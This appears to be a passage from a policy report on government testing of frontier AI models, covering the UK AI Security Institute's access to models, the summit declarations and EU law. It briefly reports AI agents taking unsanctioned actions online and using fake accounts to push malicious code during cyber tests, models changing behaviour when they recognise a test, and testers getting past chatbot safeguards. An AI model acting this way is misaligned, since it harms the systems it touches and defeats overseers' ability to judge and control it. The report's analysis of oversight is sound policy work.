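The AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the technology industry, responded with a statement by its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. She welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate the security weaknesses of frontier models, including the danger that adversaries could extract sensitive training data. But she feared that the government would check models superficially in the name of security and then approve them for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation to be independent of partnerships with industry.

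The government had given her some grounds for concern. The press release on AISI's new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A separate unit ran the partnership, but the same government was now testing Anthropic's models and hoping to use them. In September 2026, Onwurah raised a similar concern in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister. She objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to keep chairing a public research funder while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic.

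Khlaaf's criticism concerns the quality and independence of the tests, so renaming the institute does not address it. AISI has answered part of it by publishing findings that are unfavourable to the industry. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge the institute's work with the defence laboratory.

### What AISI has done since

AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on two models in late 2024, before the renaming. By spring 2026 AISI was testing more models and had found major safety gaps in every leading one it examined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. One team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The team also got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI gives such findings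 to the companies, which try to fix the flaws and report back.

The clearest case is Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Ministers used the findings almost immediately in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter of 15 April warning business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had required rare expertise. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ministers cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

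The institute also kept working on loss of control. Its researchers study whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. In August and October 2026, AISI published reports on AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet during its cyber tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI would have had little reason to publicise this embarrassing failure if it had dropped the subject. It has also kept studying persuasion, and in 2025 it published evidence that chatbots can change people's political opinions. That topic fits loosely under crime and national security, so the new remit seems less narrow in practice than the announcement suggested.

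The Star puts AISI's staff at roughly 100 people and its government backing at £360 million (about $480 million). That must be a total for several years, since Transformer's comparison with the American centre implies funding nearer $90 million a year. More money is coming. The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office did not say what share AISI would receive.

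Money only partly solves the staffing problem. Employees below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to join. If the institute relies on people accepting such a large loss of income for a few years, it could struggle to keep its expertise.

AISI is also less open than its published reports might suggest. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that later published *Guardrails for growth*, complained to AISI's director in September that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date finally offered fell when MPs were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). His inquiry needed AISI's evidence. The delay may have been only poor administration, but a public body with no statute setting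 out its duties should be especially careful to answer to Parliament.

Kyle's assurance was roughly accurate for the testing of dangerous abilities. AISI changed its name and dropped bias from its remit, but it continued to get models early, publish some of its findings and study loss of control. The change was a loss for anyone who wanted a public body to examine frontier models for discrimination. For a coalition concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the renaming is weak evidence that a founder lowered its standards.

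### The directors' warning of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and the government published their four-page letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

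Burnham read two passages by the directors to senior MPs on 30 November, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the first, the directors wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. In the second, they warned that on the present course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they were highly uncertain about this, and about whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement.

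According to measurements in the letter, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Task length grows almost threefold in a year with an eight-month doubling time and more than fivefold with a five-month one. A testing body that misses one model therefore can't rely for long on what it learned from the previous one.

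The warning implies a limit to what any entry condition could achieve. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous, but it does not provide a way to make the model safe, and the directors doubt that such methods will work on stronger systems. A coalition would therefore be wrong to treat a completed test as proof that a model is safe. Testing is still worth demanding, because a government that knows about a danger can at least delay a release or prepare its defences, as British ministers tried to do after the Mythos results.

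Burnham asked AISI to make the letter public, which suggests that Britain, as a founder, does not want to play down frontier risks. He also asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI is thus becoming an author of standards for other countries, but it still has no legal right to the models it would need to apply them.

### A duty that Britain has not enacted

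Developers give AISI their models voluntarily. They have reason to, since skilled outsiders find flaws for free and a government's interest may reassure customers. But they also decide what to withhold. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies build and train the leading models, which could help them judge where to look for hidden problems.

The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that made a firmer promise, to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie quoted the promise and urged the new prime minister to keep it, arguing that the dangers are no longer largely hypothetical, as they were in 2024.

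In September 2026, Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, because the country lacked the necessary power and data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

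This was a weak argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright holders can sue a developer who trains a model on their work without permission, but that is different from a ban on training. Even a ban on training in Britain would not affect models that companies train in California and sell in London, and AISI mostly tests such models.

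In practice, Burnham has instead focused on reaching an international agreement before legislating at home. At the same conference he promised a new global code on AI, which by November had become the proposed Manchester Compact. He has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he has not said he will require them to accept it.

In the meantime, Britain could fairly ask an applicant to maintain a competent institute, seek early access from developers and publish some results, because it does all of that itself. Requiring an applicant to pass a testing law would be a double standard, unless Britain could point to a relevant difference.

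Almost every applicant shares Britain's most obvious excuse, its lack of jurisdiction over most frontier developers. Britain is arguably worse placed than most to use it, since Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London.

A better defence for Burnham is that states often negotiate a common rule before any of them has it in national law, and proposing a rule is not hypocritical if it would bind the proposer from the same day as everyone else. This defence works if all members enter the agreement together, but it fails if Britain is already a member without a testing law and newcomers must enact one before they can join.

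There is also a practical case for waiting to legislate. If Britain acted alone, American companies might delay their products there or become less generous with AISI, which has benefited from their goodwill. That risk is plausible, but its size is unknown. The case weakened considerably in September 2026, when AISI lost early access to some models even though Britain had not passed a law.

### How British testers lost early access

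The first warning came with the American export controls in June. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered any foreign national, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Read literally, that included British government scientists as well as foreign customers. A week after the controls ended, Byrne told ministers at a hearing that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan did not dispute this, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

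In July, news outlets also reported that the White House was taking over decisions about who could use restricted models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners, citing two unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed.

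Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had been absent from Anthropic's pre-release tests. Testers would especially want access to this model because it was designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences and had relaxed safeguards.

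Anthropic explained that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to collaborate closely with companies, including Anthropic, but did not address AISI's lack of access to the model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week, although OpenAI had put that model's cyber abilities in its "critical" class, so whatever kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI did not yet apply to every dangerous American model.

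In Parliament on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the withheld model. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Two days before Politico's report, Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations, and the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI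 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took the request to apply to these launches and called it AISI's second blow in a month. It is less certain whether AISI had seen any of the three models beforehand.

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was security, because the government wanted to be sure that American systems were safe before companies shared the models with partners. The second, the official said, was that "they're American companies" and the administration's policy had always been to review every new frontier model first.

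Security is a serious reason for the United States to get access first, but a much weaker reason to make AISI wait. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software, the government of the country where it was built will want to repair its own networks before many others can use the model. But giving access to a few dozen scientists in an allied government adds little to the danger, and they might find a flaw that the Americans missed.

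Nationality is a more troubling reason because it has no end date. The security argument for delay ends once American networks are secure, but the developers will still be American. The claim that this had always been the policy is also hard to check. AISI had received Mythos and Fable before release and had tested Astra in its launch week. American testers may have seen all three first, in which case the official was right and the policy had not hurt the British until September.

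If AISI has to test second, it may not get to test before release at all. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 October and plans to launch it on the 31st. If American agencies take the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows and AISI must wait for them, AISI gets the model on launch day. It could test the model before release only if the two governments worked in parallel or the developer postponed the launch. AISI had less than a week with one earlier Anthropic model, so even a short delay could leave it no time to test.

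### The reported reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access without conflict with the White House. Reuters presented this as a softer stance on international safety work. When The Straits Times carried the story the next day, neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had responded to Reuters' questions. The reported reversal is therefore less well supported than the original request, which a British official had confirmed.

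The administration had withdrawn its objection, but the companies could still refuse AISI access, and there is no clear public confirmation that it has since received a new model before release. The best hint that it has is indirect. In October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of how Mythos 5 had behaved in the British cyber tests, and they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had evidently examined some newer models by then, but it could have done so after their release.

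Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late November about their research and the pace of progress. Neither his government nor the companies have announced that regular early access has fully resumed, though an announcement would have suited all of them. Their silence is weak evidence because much of AISI's work is confidential, but an applicant would be unwise to assume that the old arrangement is back.

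### What an applicant cannot build for itself

AISI had most of what a coalition could ask of a testing body: money, skilled staff, a good reputation and a government closely allied with the main developers' home country. It still lost access to at least one important model because of a decision in Washington. A smaller country would probably have fared worse. Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026 after AISI's chief technology officer visited to advise its leaders, and other governments may accept Burnham's offer of British expertise. That expertise will help them run tests, but it won't give them the power to make an American company send them a model.

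An applicant to a coalition that includes the United States could hire a hundred specialists, pass a law against selling untested models, and still fail a rule that every member must test frontier models before release. Suppose an American developer finished a powerful model and Washington asked it to keep the model in the United States for a month. If the applicant's testers received the model only on the day of release, the applicant would break the rule because of Washington's request, and the United States would still have a say in whether to admit it.

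The applicant could enforce its law and ban the model until its testers had finished. Its citizens would then go without the model, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against the country's hospitals and banks. A national law therefore gives a small market some bargaining power but not much protection.

Narayan wants Britain to respond to this kind of dependence by gaining leverage. He told Byrne's committee that Britain would not spend a huge amount of public money on its own frontier language model, but would become strong in selected areas, such as the design of certain chips, so that others needed it too. He was speaking mainly about computing hardware, but early access to a model is a similar kind of input. The plan might work for Britain over the five years he had in mind, but few applicants have comparable industries, and none could build them in time to meet an entry condition.

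A fair condition would therefore have to separate an applicant's own failures from those that another member causes. The applicant should be responsible for its staff, its methods and requesting the model early enough. If the developer's home government then blocks the request, that government is in breach, even if it is a founder and the applicant is the one being examined.

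## The 2025 Paris summit and the renaming of the testing network

The founders also changed their joint public language. Leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 issued a statement that did not mention testing, and that December the Network's members removed "safety" from its name. Neither change directly took away a tester's access to models, because the Network had none of its own. But an applicant that wants to know what the founders think of testing will probably start with the summit statements, because governments publish those and keep many test results private.

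### What three summits agreed about testing before release

In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union gave developers of unusually powerful AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, "including through systems for safety testing", but did not specify when the testing should happen. The UK government's summary of a smaller session at the summit on 2 November specified that external tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". China, India and Brazil supported the declaration but did not take part in that session.

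The governments in that smaller session were vaguer at Seoul in May 2024. Their main text, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), supports AI safety institutes and notes a set of safety commitments by companies, but does not mention testing. The annexed statement of intent, which the UK government published separately, does mention testing, but it concerns "commercially and publicly available AI systems", most of which developers have already released.

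A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific, recognising their increasing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions that could pose severe risks. Their examples included models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. According to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, they also planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

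The Paris statement contains no thresholds, and its full text, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, does not include the words "frontier", "testing" or "evaluation". The signatories wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, and they praised the two earlier summits, but they wrote only "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" about what those summits had agreed. Their closest reference to testing was the word "audit", in a list of projects that a new platform for public interest AI would support.

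| Text | Who agreed | Words on testing | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "systems for safety testing" | Not specified |
| Bletchley chair's statement, November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | "before and after those models are deployed" | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' texts, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | "research, testing, and/or developing guidance" | Not specified |
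| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "credible external evaluations" | Not specified |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, in the Canadian list | None | No |

The explicit promise to test before release had already disappeared by the Seoul summit, although the leaders there acknowledged the Bletchley chair's statement in their annex. The Paris statement omitted the subject altogether, leaving testing off its list of priorities. Most of the countries that signed it had never made the promise. Nine of the eleven parties that had made it also signed, but they did not retract it by doing so.

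### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign

The number of signatories grew after the summit, and Climate Action later counted 61 countries and the two regional bodies. China, India and France signed, and every member of the Network except Britain and the United States did too.

Britain and the United States seem to have had nearly opposite objections to the declaration. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. The United States gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette noted, but it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

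Some people doubted the British explanation. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions earlier reports that Britain would stay out because the Americans had raised concerns about the wording. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The trade body UKAI praised the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests, more charitably, that Britain was willing to defend what it had begun at Bletchley.

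Two facts favour the official account. Britain signed other agreements in Paris, including one on sustainability, so it can't have shared the whole American objection. Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle renamed AISI and gave security as the reason, which is at least consistent with the complaint that the statement neglected security. Neither fact rules out that Britain also wanted to please Washington.

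### What Vance said

Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States on 11 February. He told the delegates that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), also includes his best-known remark, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He added that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

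Vance was attacking regulation more than testing, and near the end he said this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". A government could hold these views and still run a good testing laboratory, as CAISI's later work suggests. His warning to other governments matters more for a coalition. He was troubled by reports that some of them were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that America would not accept it. Four months later, Lutnick gave CAISI an instruction based on much the same position.

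### The case for a wider agenda

France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* describes the Paris summit's aim as science, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI that serves the public interest, building on the Bletchley and Seoul summits. France, with India as co-chair, invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from about 30 countries.

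Most of those countries have no frontier developer, but they have workers whose jobs may change, electricity grids that may have to supply data centres, and languages that AI systems handle badly. The Paris signatories discussed energy at an AI summit for the first time and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of "AI safety" that had focused on existential threats. They thought the statement reflected more widely shared concerns, such as human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Commerce also played a part, since France used the summit to announce more than €109 billion of planned investment in AI.

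The critics mostly objected to what the organisers had left out. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In its statement, Anthropic said governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, including through third-party evaluators. Vance's question about who benefits from safety rules applies to Anthropic because it is a large developer, but its request would also have exposed its models to more outside scrutiny.

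CSIS observed that the official programme hardly covered safety, which was discussed at side events, including some on loss of human control. Several companies had written the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, but in Paris they talked about new products and none presented its framework.

The organisers had good reasons to add subjects, but these don't explain why they removed testing. A sentence repeating what ministers had agreed at Seoul about external evaluations would have left plenty of room for jobs and energy. France may have expected such a sentence to reduce the number of signatures, since it is harder for a larger group to agree. But China, India and Brazil had all accepted "safety testing" in the Bletchley Declaration, so a mild version should have been possible.

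### The Network's new name

The Network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same.

The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reasons for the new name as the Network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with AI. Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress", and the press release described public trust as vital to the adoption of AI. None of this explains why the new name omits "safety", the change that the news service MLex highlighted in its headline,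 *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

The Network was probably renamed because the old name no longer suited the United States or Britain, which had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. American participation was valuable to the other members because CAISI has agreements with companies that build many of the leading models. It was also in some doubt, since the United States, the Network's first chair, was not among the listed participants in the joint tests of February and July 2025. It did send a representative to the members' meeting in Vancouver that July, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. CAISI then hosted the San Diego discussions. The new name may have made hosting them easier, though no government has given this as a reason for the change.

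CAISI used the administration's language to defend its membership in the Network. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The same notice credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, although CAISI did not get that name until seven months later.

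### Whether the technical work shrank

The Network ran its second joint test around the time of the Paris summit. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), dated the day the summit opened, describes the exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. French evaluators took part while their country's diplomats were finishing a statement that did not mention tests.

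A third exercise followed in July, the largest the members had run until then. It tested AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led one of its two parts, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Even for the best combinations of model and risk, the agents passed only 60 to 70 per cent of the safety tasks, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise on conversation. The models and topics differed and the dataset was small, so UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* treats the gap only as a hint that agents are harder to make safe.

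The findings on method were more useful. The testers used other AI models to grade the agents' behaviour, and these graders disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases, usually because they were too lenient. Britain led the second part, on cyberattacks. Software faults in the test environment turned up in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed there, so the results may have understated what the agents could do. A state with a poorly built test could therefore report in good faith that a model was safe when it wasn't.

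After the renaming, the members published mostly guidance. In February 2026 they listed eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They left other questions open, such as how much evaluators should share about dangerous abilities. None of the eight points concerns when in a model's life testing should take place.

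The Network's members planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit later that month to compare lessons, try their methods on real uses of AI and agree on priorities. This working agenda for evaluators included no promise by governments to test models before release. CAISI announced before the summit that it would continue to advocate for American interests in these discussions.

In July the members met again, in Seoul, and completed their first full guidance document. According to AISI, it is meant for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. France's institute also published advice for testers with little time or money, suggesting that they first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. It would be sensible for any coalition to answer the same questions before writing an entry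 condition.

The members ran three joint tests in the nine months to July 2025, and AISI's accounts of the Network's work in 2026 do not mention a fourth. Joint testing may have slowed while written guidance increased, but any slowdown began months before the Network was renamed. The joint tests were also exercises in testing methods from the start and were never used to decide whether a developer could release a model, so the Network had no pre-deployment testing to weaken. Its next guidance will concentrate on agents, so it is still working on difficult subjects.

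### What an applicant can quote

Summit statements are weak evidence of whether testing will happen. The leaders at Bletchley agreed on tests before release, but within months some developers were withholding models from the British institute. The Network held its largest testing exercise five months after the leaders in Paris left testing out of their statement.

An applicant can still cite the Paris statement in an argument. Suppose France and Japan belonged to a coalition that required Brazil to test frontier models before release. Brazil could point out that all three had signed a statement of shared AI priorities in Paris that left out testing. France could reply that omitting testing is different from rejecting it, and that models have become far more dangerous since. This is a good reply to the charge that the condition is unjustified, but it does less to reassure Brazil that France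 will still care about testing after the next political shift, so the damage is mainly to credibility.

Brazil could not use the Paris statement in the same way against Britain or the United States, because neither signed it. Britain could cite its refusal as proof that it wanted more on security. Against Washington, Brazil would do better to quote Vance or the eight points of February 2026. CAISI contributed to those points, and NIST noted that they reflected much of its own work. In June, American officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. The points are not binding, and they cover how to write a report rather than whether to publish it. But the members also recommended that outsiders be able to repeat a test, which seems hard to do without a public report.

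## The 2026 declarations: which states ask for testing and what they require at home

Governments took up AI testing again in September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer and the heads of the largest American AI companies began to warn about where their own work was heading. Over the next ten weeks, governments issued two joint declarations and Britain proposed an international compact. All three texts cover checks on frontier models, but they differ on who must carry out the checks and whether a developer may refuse them.

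### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly. The Call is dated 21 September, and its signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries in the version the Dutch government published a day later, so another government may have joined overnight.

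The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

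The word "mandatory" appears only in the Call's request to companies. A company can make tests compulsory for its own staff, but only a government can make them compulsory for the company, and the signatories neither promised to pass such a law nor asked other governments to. A prime minister could therefore honour every line of the Call without sending a bill to parliament, although most of the signatories probably meant that governments should require the testing.

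The Call also sets no minimum period for the tests and no consequence for a bad result. It contains no request to publish the findings, since its passages on transparency cover only safety protocols and incidents.

Støre gave the clearest reason for the Call in the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). He wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, and said that managing the risks would take political action. Three weeks later, Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026) reported that Støre's government in Norway was still working on a new AI safety strategy.

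Other leaders may still endorse the Call, and they need only sign it, whatever testing their own countries do.

### The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security

Nine governments and nine companies signed a longer text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), in Paris on 9 November. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or the Chinese developers.

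The developers promised much less on outside testing than the Call had requested. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The text does not require this evaluation to happen before release.

A developer that refuses a test would break a mandatory rule, but it may still comply with the Paris declaration, because it can argue that the test was not appropriate and the declaration names nobody to decide. In September, Anthropic decided to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Britain and Anthropic have both since signed the declaration. If Anthropic kept a model from AISI again, it could point to its existing arrangements with the American government, and Britain would have trouble proving a breach. The Call might not help Britain either, since an American evaluator might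 satisfy it.

In a more demanding passage of the declaration, the signatories commit to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with credible independent evaluation. That would cover the weeks before release and also models that a company uses only internally. But the standards are those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so the commitment requires nothing in a country that has set none for frontier models. It therefore requires more in Finland, where EU law applies, than in Britain, which has no statute setting such standards.

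The Paris signatories went further than the Call on publication. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include test results and tools. The developers also promised mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. A state that had to show its testing record to a coalition could use the repository as evidence, and it could fairly complain if Britain or France contributed nothing.

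Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. Fifteen countries that had backed the Call in its Finnish version are missing from the Paris list, as is the European Commission. Their absence doesn't mean they objected, because the declaration came out of a particular meeting to which some may not have been invited. The Paris signatories also cited the Call as part of the groundwork for their own text. The softer wording may have been a concession to get developers to sign, though no government has said so.

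### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The Manchester Compact has no signatories yet. In the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published on 30 November, the British government set out its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
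- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts is the closest to a testing rule, but it doesn't specify what the experts would do. They would check how a developer manages risk, which could mean attacking the model for a month or reading the company's paperwork. The phrase "can check" also leaves open whether a developer must let them in. Burnham did not mention mandatory tests or set a deadline before release for the check. The standards that AISI is due to publish before the G20 leaders meet in Miami may fill some of these gaps.

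Burnham has a diplomatic reason to be vague, because he would probably lose US support at once if he began by proposing compulsory tests. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) says he told reporters in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its ties with the European Union, the United States and China, and that he would assure Donald Trump of a measured approach.

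Britain's first task at the G20 will be to get agreement on technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to rally rich countries behind stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The Greek headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", but Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, that it needs to include both the United States and China. A coalition of the willing could start next year with firm rules, but it might have no authority over most frontier developers. Including both powers would give it that authority but would almost certainly weaken its requirements.

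Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the government wants this agreement before any domestic AI law. The compact may therefore become the first draft of a British statute.

The three texts would treat the same conduct differently. Suppose a developer tests a new model for three weeks, gives no outsider access to it and then puts it on sale. The developer has ignored the Call, which asks for independent evaluation. Under the Paris Declaration, it could claim that outside evaluation was not appropriate, though the claim would be weak for a model with obvious cyber abilities. It might comply with the Manchester Compact if it let experts review its records a month later.

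### What European law requires

The EU's member states come closest to having the law the Call implies. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave). Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models.

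The developer performs the evaluation. Article 55, which creates the duty, does not require the evaluation to happen before release. The timing comes from a recital, under which developers should evaluate a model in particular before first putting it on the market. Recitals are part of the preamble and guide courts, but create no duty by themselves. Calling this a requirement to test before release is reasonable, though a lawyer could dispute it.

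Developers may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or they searched properly and found nobody qualified. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still evaluate its models, but it can try to satisfy the Act by other means.

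The AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's information is inadequate or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before launch, and the AI Office has no duty to test any model itself.

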